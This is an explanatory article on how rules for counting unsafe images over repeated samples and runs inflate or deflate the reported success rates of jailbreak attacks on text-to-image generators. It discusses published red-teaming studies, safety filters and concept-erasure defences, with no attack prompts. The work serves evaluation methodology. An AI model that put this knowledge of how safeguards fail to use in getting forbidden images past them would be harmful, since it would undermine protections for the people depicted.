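# How counting rules over repeated images and repeated runs change the reported success rate of attacks on image generators

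## What an attack success rate counts

A text-to-image generator is an AI model that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make about 4 billion images a week with that company's tools. Developers forbid some kinds of pictures, such as sexual images of real people, and build safeguards to keep the generator from producing them. To measure how well the safeguards work, testers attack them with written or computed prompts meant to produce a forbidden picture, and count how often the attacks succeed. They usually publish the result as a single percentage, the attack success rate (ASR).

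A test usually produces more than one image for each forbidden subject. The tester may generate four or ten images per prompt and may repeat the whole attack several times. When only some of the images are unsafe, the tester has to decide which mixes of safe and unsafe images count as a success, and the reported success rate depends heavily on that decision.

### One prompt, many images

Most current generators start with random noise. According to *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the main model families all repeatedly apply a learned correction to the noise, guided by the prompt, until an image is left. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so a new seed gives a new picture. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) gives the example of making five different pictures of tulips by running the generator on the same text from five samples of noise.

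Some starting noises give a picture that fits the prompt even when the prompt steers only weakly, while others give one that drifts from the prompt even under strong steering. *Determinism of Randomness* (Yan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) also reports that changing only the seed can greatly change the composition and how faithfully the picture follows the text. In a safety test, each picture generated from an attack prompt is therefore one draw, with some chance of being unsafe.

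Even fixing the seed does not guarantee the same image. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran six generators on three types of graphics processor with the prompt and seed held fixed. Exact repeats of a run produced bit-identical images. But running the same request in a batch with others instead of alone changed the image in nearly every configuration. The only exceptions were HiDream-O1 at two of its three numerical precisions. Anyone who repeats a published safety test on different hardware may therefore get different images. Whether the success rate would also change is an open question, because Conde and colleagues used harmless prompts (brick walls, stripes, scoreboards) and found that most of the altered images were as valid as the originals.

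### Safeguards and detectors

A safeguard can act at several points. A prompt filter checks the text before the generator starts, and an output checker examines the finished image. Concept erasure acts between the two, altering the model's parameters so that it can no longer readily draw a given thing. As Zheng and colleagues point out, filters and checkers protect only a hosted service. Once a developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone can run the model without a filter or checker, so much of the research on open models concerns erasure.

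The pattern of failures also depends on where the safeguard sits. A filter that rejects a prompt normally blocks every image from that prompt, whereas an output checker can block three images and let the fourth through.

The tester also needs a checker, to label the images that come out. This checker, called the detector, is a classifier or AI judge that usually gives each image a score and labels it unsafe if the score passes a threshold. A common detector for nudity is NudeNet, which looks for exposed body parts. Testers choose its threshold, and papers from the same month use different ones. The threshold is 0.45 in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), 0.6 in *Erased but Recoverable* (2026), and 0.8 in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), which sets it high to offset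 NudeNet's many false alarms at lower values. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses two thresholds, 0.45 for one generator and 0.6 for another, each to match earlier work on that generator. So the label on a single image already depends on the tester's choice of threshold, before any labels are combined.

### The four levels of a test

A test starts with a goal, which is one forbidden thing that the tester tries to obtain, usually written as one base prompt in a test set. A run is one complete execution of the attack procedure on that goal, with its own random seed or settings. Each run produces an attack prompt, which is the text sent to the generator. This may be the base prompt unchanged or a reworked version of it. The generator then produces images from the attack prompt.

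The detector labels only images, so to judge a prompt, run or goal, the tester needs an aggregation rule that turns many labels into one success or failure. The tester can apply such a rule in two main places.

One step is deciding from an attack prompt's images whether the prompt succeeded. Under a k-of-n rule, it succeeds if at least k of its n images are unsafe. The most lenient version is any-of-n, where k = 1. Papers often call the any-of-four success rate "ASR-4". *Mind the Gap* (2026), for example, reports both ASR-4 and ASR-1, which uses one image per prompt.

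A counting rule also applies when the results of several runs are combined into one result for a goal. Under an any-of-m rule, also called the union over runs, a goal counts as reached if at least one of m runs succeeds. Unions can also pool things other than repeated runs. For three of its attacks, *VisualErase* (2026) pools the outputs of the standard test and the attack for each case before computing the success rate, so a case can count as a success even if only the standard test succeeded.

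A tester can also count individual images instead of applying such a rule. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) generates ten images per prompt and scores each prompt by the proportion that the classifier flags. A prompt with one flagged image scores 0.1, whereas an any-of-10 rule would count it as a full success.

### Thirty-two images, counted several ways

Suppose a tester has four goals, A to D, and makes two runs at each. Every run ends with one attack prompt, and every attack prompt yields four images. That makes 32 images, eight per goal. Suppose also that the detector labels all of them correctly and finds this many unsafe ones:

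| Goal | Unsafe images in run 1 (of 4) | Unsafe images in run 2 (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the 32 images (31.25%) are unsafe. Since every goal has the same number of images, this percentage is also the single-sample rate, which is the chance that one randomly drawn image is unsafe, averaged over the goals.

Under the any-of-4 rule, the attack succeeds for two of the four goals in run 1, or 50%, because the prompts for A and B each produce at least one unsafe image. The rate in run 2 is also 50%, but for A and C. If the tester takes the union of the two runs, the rate rises to 75%, because A, B and C have each succeeded at least once.

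If the tester requires at least two unsafe images out of four, B no longer counts, because it has only one. Run 1 now gives 25% (only A) and run 2 gives 50% (A and C). The mean is 37.5% and the union is 50%. If all four images must be unsafe, only A in run 1 qualifies, so the rates are 25% for run 1 and 0% for run 2, with a mean of 12.5%.

| Rule for an attack prompt | Run 1 | Run 2 | Mean of the runs | Any of the two runs |
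|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 4 images | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| At least 2 of 4 images | 25% | 50% | 37.5% | 50% |
| At least 3 of 4 images | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| All 4 images | 25% | 0% | 12.5% | 25% |

Success rates that use all 32 images therefore range from 12.5% to 75%, and all of them are arithmetically correct. A reader who saw 31.25% in one paper and 75% in another would probably conclude that the second attack was more than twice as strong.

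The figures differ partly because some rules are stricter than others and partly because the attempt budget changes. The attempt budget is the number of outputs per goal that could count as a success. It is one image for the single-sample rate, four for any-of-4 in one run, and eight for the union over both runs. Goal B counts as a success only because the tester generated several images and kept the most successful one.

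Real tests show gaps of the same size. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, generated ten images for each prompt in a public set of risky prompts and counted unsafe results by image and by prompt. On the generator FLUX.1 Dev with no added defence, 24.74% of the images were unsafe, but 53.97% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image. This difference of 29 percentage points is larger than the effect of the best defence in the comparison, their own, which lowered the prompt-level figure by 16 points.

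The counting rule can also change whether a defence appears to work. A defence called SAeUron reduced the share of unsafe images on FLUX.1 Dev from 24.74% to 21.02%, but raised the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image from 53.97% to 57.31%. The same thing happened on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, so the result is less likely to be due to chance. The defence slightly lowers the risk of getting an unsafe image for someone who generates one image per prompt, but slightly raises it for someone who generates ten.

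### What the number is meant to estimate

Statisticians call the quantity that a number is meant to estimate its estimand. The term is standard in medical research, and training material on clinical trials from ICH, the international body that harmonises drug regulation, defines it as "what is to be estimated". The 31.25% and the 75% above come from the same images but have different estimands. The 31.25% estimates how often a single generated image is unsafe, while the 75% estimates the share of goals a tester reaches with two runs of four images each.

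Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use a hypothetical drug trial to show why two rates must measure the same thing to be compared. After three years, 40% of the patients on the standard treatment are alive, against 65% of those on a new one. Both figures measure three-year survival. But suppose the researchers had compared three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under the new one. Anyone alive after three years was also alive after two, so the comparison would favor the new treatment even if it worked no better. Adding patients would not fix this, because it would only give more precise estimates of two different quantities.

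An any-of-8 rate has the same kind of built-in advantage over a single-sample rate. Chouldechova and colleagues call the missing requirement conceptual coherence, which means checking that it makes sense to compare the quantities two success rates estimate before comparing the rates. They argue that no serious medical study would make the survival mistake, but that its equivalent is common in research on attacks on AI systems. Their evidence comes from a close reading of several well-known studies of language models and from their own experiments. It shows that the mistake occurs in prominent work, but not how often it occurs in studies of image generators.

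They also object to the name. "Attack success rate" suggests the share of attacks that succeed, but studies normally compute the share of goals that the attacks reach. In the 32-image example, four of the eight attack prompts produced at least one unsafe image, so 50% of the attacks succeeded under the any-of-4 rule, but they reached three of the four goals, or 75%. Goal-level success depends on how the tester combines the attempts, so a more lenient rule can raise the ASR with no change to the attack. Some image papers also use ASR for a share of images, as Xue and colleagues do for one of their two measures.

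The labels that papers give their rates don't identify the counting rule. Chouldechova and colleagues list six estimands that papers call "attack success rate", and found no accepted terms for telling them apart. Their clearest example is "Top-1". In one large comparison of attacks on language models, it means that a goal counts if any of the available attacks reaches it. In the paper that introduced the GPTFuzzer attack, it means the success rate of the single best attack across all goals. If the two runs in the example had used two fixed prompt templates, then under any-of-4 the first definition would give 75% and the second 50%.

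Developers' own reports can also leave the counting rule unclear. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a live service with a check that refuses some requests outright, a monitor on everything that goes into the generator, and the same monitor on the finished image. In a test with prompts designed to be difficult, unsafe images got past all these safeguards for 1.09% of prompts with one of the two new models and 1.41% with the other, compared with 1.64% for the previous version. None of these differences was statistically significant. Each prompt is assigned exactly one outcome (safe image, blocked, or unsafe image shown), so the unit is the prompt, but OpenAI does not state how many images it generated for each. If it generated one, 1.09% is a single-sample rate, but if it generated four and counted any unsafe one, the rate for a single image could be as low as about a quarter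 of that.

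## Counting a prompt as successful when at least k of n images are unsafe

The effect of a counting rule on a single attack prompt follows from elementary probability. Suppose that each image from the prompt has the same chance, p, of being unsafe, and that the images are independent, so one unsafe image does not change the chance that another is unsafe. These assumptions are reasonable if the tester uses a new random seed for every image, because the prompt and the generator stay fixed and only the starting noise changes.

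The images are not independent when one event affects them all, such as a filter rejecting the prompt. The formulas in this section therefore apply to prompts that have passed any such filter.

### The formula

Suppose a prompt produces four images and counts as successful when at least two are unsafe. If each image is independently unsafe with probability p, the chance that the first two are unsafe and the last two are safe is p × p × (1 − p) × (1 − p). There are six ways to choose which two images are unsafe, so the chance of exactly two is 6p²(1 − p)². Similarly, the chance of exactly three is 4p³(1 − p), and the chance of four is p⁴. The prompt's chance of success is the sum of these three probabilities. With p = 0.1, that is 0.0486 + 0.0036 + 0.0001 = 0.0523, or 5.23%.

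For any k and n, write C(n, j) for the number of ways to choose j images out of n. The chance that at least k of the n images are unsafe is then

**Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = k, k + 1, …, n.**

The chance that at least k of n images are unsafe is the upper part of the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin.

An any-of-n rule fails only if all n images are safe, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n images must be unsafe, the probability of success is pⁿ. A majority rule sets k to the smallest whole number above n/2. For five images, k is 3 and the probability of success is 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

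| Chance that one image is unsafe | Any of 4 | At least 2 of 4 | At least 3 of 5 | All 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.94% | 0.06% | 0.001% | 0.000001% |
| 10% | 34.39% | 5.23% | 0.86% | 0.01% |
| 24% | 66.64% | 24.50% | 9.33% | 0.33% |
| 50% | 93.75% | 68.75% | 50.00% | 6.25% |

If every prompt in a test set had the same p, these percentages would also be the expected success rates for the whole set. The third row is close to the 24.74% of images that Xue and colleagues found unsafe on FLUX.1 Dev.

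In the any-of-4 column, the relative inflation is largest where attacks rarely work. The rule almost quadruples a 1% rate but less than doubles a 50% rate. For rare failures, the any-of-n rate is roughly n times p until that product becomes large. With p = 1%, ten images give 9.6%, 25 give 22.2%, and it takes 69 to reach 50%.

### Which rules raise the rate and which lower it

Counting over several images can make an attack look stronger or weaker, depending on k. If the first image is unsafe with probability p, the any-of-n rule (k = 1) gives a success rate of at least p, because an unsafe first image is already enough and the other images can only add to the chance. Under the all-of-n rule (k = n), the rate can't exceed p, because the other images must be unsafe as well as the first.

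The any-of-n success rate also has an upper limit of n times the single-image rate, p. A prompt's n images include np unsafe ones on average, and every successful prompt has at least one.

When k is greater than 1 but less than n, the rule lowers small success rates and raises large ones. Let p be the probability that a single image is unsafe. When p is small, a rule that requires two unsafe images needs an unlikely event to happen twice, and p² is much smaller than p. When p is large, the prompt succeeds more often than a single image would, because it can succeed even if some images are safe. At some value of p in between, the rule leaves the rate unchanged.

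For 2-of-4, this crossing point is where the formula equals p, so 6p² − 8p³ + 3p⁴ = p. Apart from the solutions p = 0 and p = 1, this reduces to 3p² − 5p + 1 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is (5 − √13)/6, or about 0.232. If 24% of a tester's images are unsafe, the 2-of-4 rule would therefore give almost the same figure as counting images. At 10% the rule would nearly halve the figure, and at 50% it would raise it by more than a third.

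The 3-of-5 rule's success rate equals the per-image unsafe rate p at a crossing point of exactly 0.5. Among five images, either most are unsafe or most are safe, and at p = 0.5 the two outcomes are equally likely. The 3-of-4 rule crosses at about 0.768, which is 1 minus the crossing point for 2-of-4.

The crossing point also depends on n. If a tester requires two unsafe images but generates ten instead of four, the crossing point drops from about 23% to about 2.5%. Requiring at least two unsafe images is therefore fairly strict for four images but lenient for ten, so a paper needs to report both k and n to describe its rule.

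The rules also change how much stronger one attack seems than another. If one attack produces unsafe images 24% of the time and another 50%, the second is about twice as strong per image. Under any-of-4 it looks only 1.4 times as strong, because neither rate can exceed 100%. Under 3-of-5 it looks 5.4 times as strong, and under all-of-4 almost 19 times.

Their order stays the same under every rule, however, because each formula rises with p. The model therefore cannot reproduce the result for SAeUron, a defence that lowered the share of unsafe images but raised the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image. That can happen only if p differs between prompts.

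### Taking the highest score among n images

Some testers combine scores instead of labels. They run the detector on all n images, keep the highest score and compare it with the threshold. This is equivalent to any-of-n, because the highest score passes the threshold exactly when at least one score does. More generally, a k-of-n rule is the same as a threshold on the k-th highest score, so 3-of-5 applies the threshold to the median score and all-of-n applies it to the lowest.

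Generating more images can have the same effect as lowering the threshold. Suppose a detector's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.8. One image passes 20% of the time. Three images all score below 0.8 with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so at least one passes 48.8% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 0.512 would give the same rate with only one image. If F(t) is the share of images that score no higher than t, then threshold t′ for one image is equivalent to threshold t for n images when F(t′) = F(t)ⁿ.

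Chin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay*, generated three images per attack prompt and counted the prompt as successful if any one was unsafe. In their tests for nudity, an image counted as unsafe if one NudeNet model found sensitive body parts or another gave a score above 0.8. Because either model could flag an image and one flagged image was enough, the test was more lenient than a reader might assume from the 0.8 threshold alone.

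How closely the effect of lowering the threshold matches the effect of generating more images depends on the detector. Many classifiers give most images a score near 0 or 1. Suppose 88% of images score below 0.1, 10% score above 0.9 and only 2% fall in between. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the single-image rate only from 10% to 12%. Keeping the threshold at 0.9 and generating four independent images raises the prompt's rate to 34.4% if any unsafe image counts as a success.

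Lowering the threshold for calling an image unsafe can produce the same success rate as increasing n. The lower threshold counts milder images as unsafe, whereas generating more images per prompt makes rare unsafe ones more likely to appear. Someone worried about very explicit images would want to know which change produced the rate.

### The rules that papers on image generators use

Some papers avoid the choice of k by counting images instead of prompts. In *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025) tested models from which developers had tried to remove Van Gogh's style, nudity or objects such as churches. For each attack method, they made 50 attack prompts and ten images per prompt, then calculated the share of the 500 images that a classifier recognised as the erased concept. They state the calculation plainly but give no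 reason for preferring it to a count of prompts.

The counting rule matters for the paper's main result, a success rate about ten times that of earlier attacks. On one model with Van Gogh's style removed, the paper's attack reached 64.0% and the best earlier attack 6.6%. If every prompt had its method's average chance of success on each image, an any-of-10 rule would turn these figures into almost 100% and about 50%, reducing the tenfold lead to a twofold one with the same images.

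#### Any of four

Most papers that count prompts use an "any" rule (k = 1), often with four images. The label "ASR-4" apparently goes back to *MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper first released in November 2023. Yang and colleagues define ASR-N as the share of prompts that get past a simple word filter and produce forbidden content in at least one of N images. They report ASR-4 and ASR-1 side by side, so readers can see how much the rule adds, but they do not explain why they chose four.

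Yang and colleagues may have chosen four images because that was how many fitted in their graphics card's memory, although they do not say so. According to the supplement to *MMA-Diffusion*, they ran their experiments on a card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and generating four images at a time with the generator SDXL used about that much.

In the supplement, Yang and colleagues also raised n for an open reimplementation of DALL·E 2. Its images were blurrier and matched the prompts less well, which lowered the attack's success rate, so they generated 25 images per prompt instead of four. This used about as much memory as generating four with SDXL. They described the resulting rate as comparable to SDXL's. Averaged over three detectors, it was 59.66%, against 73.70% for SDXL with four images.

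Per image, the two generators were nothing like each other: 4.92% for the DALL·E 2 reimplementation and 44.84% for SDXL. The extra images hid most of a ninefold difference. Equal memory use is a sensible way to share out computing time, but it does not give two generators equal chances to fail. (The one-image figures for the other four attacks in the same comparison are unreliable. All of them are identical to the main paper's figures for SDXL, which looks like a copying error.)

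Even when N is stated, ASR-4 can be calculated over different sets of prompts. When Yang and colleagues tested the online service Midjourney, 22% of their attack prompts for adult content got past its moderation. Their ASR-4 of 18% for this category is a share of only the prompts that got through. As a share of all the prompts in the category, the figure is 3.96%, which they list separately as "overall ASR-4". A reader comparing the 18% with an ASR-4 from another paper would need to check which prompts are in each denominator.

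Later papers adopted the rule, mostly without arguing for it. *Reason2Attack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates four images per attack prompt and counts the prompt as successful if any of them is unsafe. The only reason it gives is that it follows existing work, *MMA-Diffusion*. This rule is the middle of three counting steps. First, an AI judge assesses each image from several angles and labels it by vote. The any-of-four rule is then applied to each prompt, and finally a goal counts as reached if any of up to six attack prompts succeeds. The tester may therefore generate as many as 24 images for one goal.

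*Token-Level Constraint Boundary Search for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also defines success as at least one unsafe image out of N. It reports ASR-4 and ASR-1 together, even in the abstract, so readers can tell which rule each figure uses.

A prompt filter limits how much generating extra images can raise an attack's success rate. In one test, only 5.5% of the prompts from an older attack passed the text filter, so its success rate could not have exceeded 5.5% with any number of images per prompt. With four images per prompt, it was 3.0%.

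Liu and colleagues probably measured ASR-1 using one image per prompt or a separate set of images. For one attack, they report an ASR-4 of 4.0% and an ASR-1 of 0.0%. If ASR-1 were the average over the same four images, it would be at least 1.0%, because ASR-4 can be at most four times that average. Using one image per prompt and averaging over all four estimate the same quantity, but averaging uses more of the data and so gives a steadier figure.

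By 2026 the rule had become a convention. Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, use ASR-N with four images and cite *MMA-Diffusion* for it. Unlike the others, they also give a reason based on actual use, that people may generate several images from one prompt. This supports counting more than one image but does not explain the choice of four. Their abstract reports a success rate of "up to 74.47%" without the ASR-N label or the value of N.

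#### Any of three and a majority of five

Three images per prompt is the other common choice. Chin and colleagues use it without giving a reason. They call the result a "failure rate", meaning the failure of the safeguards, so a search for "ASR" would miss it. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) first defines success for one prompt and one image, requiring that a text filter judge the prompt safe and an AI judge find the image unsafe. It then counts a prompt as successful if it passes the filter and at least one of its three images is unsafe. The attack revises each prompt over 20 rounds, so one starting prompt can produce up to 60 images.

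Majority rules seem to be less common. *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (Shahgir, Kong and colleagues, 2023) uses one to study harmless attacks that try to replace one object in a picture with another, such as a backpack with a cabin. The researchers generated five images per attack and counted a success if at least three matched the new description. Images showing both objects did not count. The paper does not explain the choice of a majority, but it suits a study of whether an attack reliably changes what the generator draws, because an any-of-5 rule would also have counted attacks that worked only by luck.

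The majority rule may have made Shahgir and colleagues' main finding look stronger. They report that attacks often work much better in one direction than in the other. Turning a swan into a horse failed in all ten attempts, while turning a horse into a swan succeeded in nine. The 3-of-5 rule widens such differences because it lowers rates below 50% and raises those above it. If 30% of the images matched in one direction and 70% in the other, the rule would report 16% and 84%, widening the gap from 40 percentage points to 67. The asymmetry could still be real, but its reported size depends partly on the rule.

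To compare the rules directly, imagine an attack in which every image has a 10% chance of being unsafe. Each paper's rule would then give the following rate for one attack prompt:

| Rule | Papers that use it | Rate for the same attack |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all images | Beerens and colleagues | 10% |
| Any of 3 | Chin and colleagues; *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* | 27.1% |
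| Any of 4 | Yang and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues; Liu and colleagues; Mustafa and colleagues | 34.4% |
| Any of 25 | *MMA-Diffusion*, for one weaker generator | 92.8% |
| At least 3 of 5 | Shahgir and colleagues | 0.9% |

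## Why the effect depends on how success is spread over prompts

The formulas for k-of-n rules describe one attack prompt with a fixed chance p that each image is unsafe. They predict the success rate of a whole test set only if every prompt has the same p. In real test sets, some prompts produce an unsafe image nearly every time, some do so occasionally, and some never get past a filter. Two test sets with the same average p can therefore have very different any-of-n rates.

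### The same average with different spreads

Suppose a tester generates four images from each of two prompts. If every image has a 50% chance of being unsafe, each prompt has a 93.75% chance of producing at least one unsafe image, which is also the expected any-of-4 rate. If the chance per image is instead 90% for one prompt and 10% for the other, the average is still 50%, but the prompts' chances of producing at least one unsafe image are 99.99% and 34.39%, so the expected any-of-4 rate falls to 67.2%. If one prompt always works and the other never does, the rate is 50% and generating more images doesn't raise it.

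The rate drops because the curve 1 − (1 − p)⁴ is steep near p = 0 and almost flat near p = 1. Raising a prompt's p from 50% to 90% adds only 6 percentage points to its chance of at least one success in four tries, while lowering p from 50% to 10% removes 59. The curve is concave, meaning that its slope falls as p rises. By Jensen's inequality, spreading the values of p around a fixed average can therefore only lower the overall rate.

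For a given average p, the any-of-n rate is highest, at 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, when all prompts have the same chance of giving an unsafe image. It is lowest, at p, when each prompt either always or never gives one.

The all-of-n rate instead rises as success is spread less evenly over prompts with the same average, because the curve pⁿ bends upwards. With four images per prompt, two prompts that each succeed 50% of the time give an all-of-4 rate of 6.25%. The rate is 32.8% if the prompts succeed 90% and 10% of the time, and 50% if they succeed 100% and 0% of the time. In that last case, every k-of-n rule gives 50%.

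### Estimating the spread from two published figures

A paper that reports both a one-image rate and an any-of-4 rate gives some information about how success is spread over prompts. In *HTS-Attack*, Gao, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested six sets of prompts on Stable Diffusion with its built-in image checker on. The checker replaces any image it flags with a black one. They generated five images for each of 200 prompts and labelled them with Q16, a classifier of inappropriate images. For the MMA-Diffusion attack, the success rate was 24.0% with one image (ASR-1) and 47.5% with four (ASR-4).

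If every prompt had a 24% chance of success per image, four images would have given a success rate of 66.6%, rather than the observed 47.5%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. For prompts with equal chances to reach 47.5%, the chance per image would have to be 14.9%, and about 30 of the 200 prompts would then have succeeded with one image, compared with 48 in the test.

The other five sets of prompts in the same test also fell short of the equal-chance prediction:

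| Attack | One image | Any of 4 | Any of 4 if all chances were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P (prompts written by people) | 16.0% | 32.5% | 50.2% |
| QF-PGD | 15.5% | 39.0% | 49.0% |
| SneakyPrompt | 19.5% | 44.0% | 58.0% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 24.0% | 47.5% | 66.6% |
| DACA | 17.0% | 32.0% | 52.5% |
| HTS-Attack | 26.0% | 50.0% | 70.0% |

Estimating the success rate under a stricter rule requires an assumption about how p varies over the prompts. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Its average is α/(α + β). Most prompts have a p close to this average when both parameters are large, and a p near 0 or 1 when both are below 1.

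If p follows a Beta distribution, the number of unsafe images among n follows the Beta-binomial distribution. The chance of exactly k unsafe images from a randomly chosen prompt is

**C(n, k) · B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β),**

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of n and B is a standard function, the beta function. For no unsafe images out of four, this reduces to a fraction. Its numerator is β(β + 1)(β + 2)(β + 3), and its denominator is the same product with α + β in place of β.

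A beta distribution with α of about 0.41 and β of about 1.29 fits the MMA-Diffusion figures well, giving an average success rate of 24.1% and an any-of-4 rate of 47.8%. In this distribution, about a third of the prompts have less than a 5% chance of success per image, and nearly a fifth have more than a 50% chance. The table compares it with the two extremes, equal chances for all prompts and an all-or-nothing split. The average is nearly the same in each column.

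| Rule | Every prompt at 24% | Beta distribution | 24% of prompts always, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 4 | 66.6% | 47.8% | 24% |
| At least 2 of 4 | 24.5% | 27.8% | 24% |
| At least 3 of 4 | 4.5% | 15.0% | 24% |
| All 4 | 0.3% | 6.0% | 24% |

The choice of rule matters much less under the Beta distribution than under equal chances. The any-of-4 rate is eight times the all-of-4 rate under the Beta distribution, compared with about 200 times under equal chances.

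A curve with two adjustable parameters can usually match two figures, so the good fit does not show that the Beta distribution is right. Other spreads also match them but give different all-of-4 rates. If 52% of the prompts have a 46% chance of success per image and the rest have none, the one-image and any-of-4 rates are again about 24% and 47.5%, but the all-of-4 rate is only 2.4%. If 14% of the prompts always work and the rest have an 11.6% chance per image, the first two rates are the same and the all-of-4 rate is 14%.

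For 2-of-4, these two alternatives give 33% and 20%. For 3-of-4, they give 13.5% and 14.5%, close to the Beta estimate. The two published figures therefore allow a fair estimate of the 3-of-4 rate but a poor one of the all-of-4 rate. To get the all-of-4 rate, a reader needs the number of unsafe images for each prompt.

### Prompt filters limit what extra images can add

A prompt filter blocks or passes all n images for a prompt together, so the any-of-n rate cannot exceed the share of prompts that pass the filter.

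*Mind the Gap*, from August 2026, shows this limit in a table of ASR-1 and ASR-4 figures. The table covers six attacks on 150 prompts, sent through every combination of two prompt filters and three generators. Two detectors, Q16 and MHSC, label the images. The figures below are for the DistilBert-NSFW filter and the MHSC detector. Each cell gives the rate with one image and then with four.

| Attack | Prompts that pass the filter | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | SDXL |
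|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 34.00% | 2.00% → 6.67% | 6.67% → 10.67% | 4.00% → 6.00% |
| SneakyPrompt | 33.33% | 13.33% → 17.33% | 9.33% → 13.33% | 13.33% → 14.67% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 2.67% | 2.67% → 2.67% | 0.00% → 1.33% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| PGJ | 60.67% | 22.00% → 28.67% | 20.67% → 28.00% | 16.67% → 20.67% |
| U3-Attack | 14.67% | 10.67% → 12.67% | 9.33% → 12.00% | 10.67% → 10.67% |
| FGD-Jail | 75.33% | 42.67% → 50.00% | 25.33% → 35.33% | 18.67% → 18.67% |

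The clearest case is MMA-Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where only four of the 150 prompts passed the filter and all four gave an unsafe image at the first attempt. The success rate was already 2.67%, and extra images could not have raised it.

The filter explains only part of the effect. FGD-Jail, the paper's own attack, got 75.33% of its prompts past the filter. With one image each on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 56.6% of those prompts succeeded. If each had had a 56.6% chance of success per image, four images per prompt would have raised the success rate over all 150 prompts to 72.7%. The actual rate was 50.00%, so the prompts that passed must also have differed in their chance of success per image.

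The spread also depends on the generator. The other filter, ShieldGemma, let through 48 of MMA-Diffusion's 150 prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the success rate was 30.00% with one image and 30.67% with four, which is close to an all-or-nothing split. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the same prompts gave 7.33% and 12.67%, a rise of almost three quarters. No fixed factor can therefore convert an ASR-4 into an ASR-1, even for one attack and one filter.

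#### When attacks change places

If extra images help one attack more than another, the ranking of the attacks can change. On SDXL with one image per prompt, FGD-Jail succeeds on 28 of 150 prompts (18.67%) and PGJ on 25 (16.67%). With four images, FGD-Jail stays at 28, but PGJ rises to 31 (20.67%). Both gaps are only three prompts, which is well within chance, so neither result shows which attack is stronger.

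Gao and colleagues' results contain a larger reversal. With OpenAI's moderation tool as the prompt filter and Q16 as the detector, MMA-Diffusion had an ASR-1 of 14.5% and QF-PGD 10.5%. With four images, QF-PGD reached 37.5% and MMA-Diffusion 26.0%. The one-image gap of eight prompts could be chance, but the four-image gap of 23 prompts is less likely to be.

The ranking reversed partly because the filter stopped more than half of MMA-Diffusion's prompts and only 1% of QF-PGD's. If every prompt had the same chance of success, QF-PGD would have reached 35.8% with four images, close to its measured rate. Its successes seem to have been occasional images from many prompts, whereas MMA-Diffusion's came repeatedly from fewer prompts. Unequal budgets can also change rankings, but they don't explain this reversal because both attacks had the same number of images.

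#### Figures that cannot come from the same images

In one table cell of *Mind the Gap*, ASR-1 is higher than ASR-4. For U3-Attack on SDXL, with the DistilBert-NSFW filter and the Q16 detector, the success rate is 13.33% with one image and 12.00% with four. This can't happen if the single image is one of the four, because any prompt that succeeds with that image also succeeds under the any-of-4 rule. Either the single images came from a separate draw, or the table has an error. The rates differ by only two prompts, so chance variation between separate draws could explain the gap.

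The paper's test of OpenAI's online model GPT-image-2 has the opposite oddity. Under Q16, U3-Attack's ASR-1 is 4.44% and its ASR-4 is 35.56%, which is eight times as high. If ASR-1 were an average over the same four images, ASR-4 could be at most four times as high. The percentages fit a sample of 45 prompts, with two succeeding with one image and 16 with four. With so few successes, a separately drawn ASR-1 can easily be half or double the true single-image rate, so it is a weak basis for estimating how success is spread over prompts.

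### How reliable a successful prompt is

An any-of-n rule counts a prompt that worked once the same as a prompt that works every time. Based on the Beta distribution fitted to the MMA-Diffusion figures, if a tester generated one new image from each prompt that succeeded under any-of-4, about 43% of the new images would be unsafe.

Chin and colleagues ran a test of this kind on image generators. They took every prompt that had succeeded under their any-of-3 rule, generated five images from it and counted the unsafe ones. They did this for their own attack, ICER, and for earlier attacks, on four protected models. Successful prompts from the earlier attacks mostly gave one or two unsafe images out of five, while those from ICER more often gave three, four or five.

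The any-of-3 rule may therefore have understated ICER's lead. Under that rule, a prompt with a 30% chance of success per image succeeds about 66% of the time, and a prompt with an 80% chance succeeds 99% of the time. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the same two prompts succeed 16% and 94% of the time. Chin and colleagues compared the attacks by how many prompts reached the 60% mark, which is equivalent to the 3-of-5 rule.

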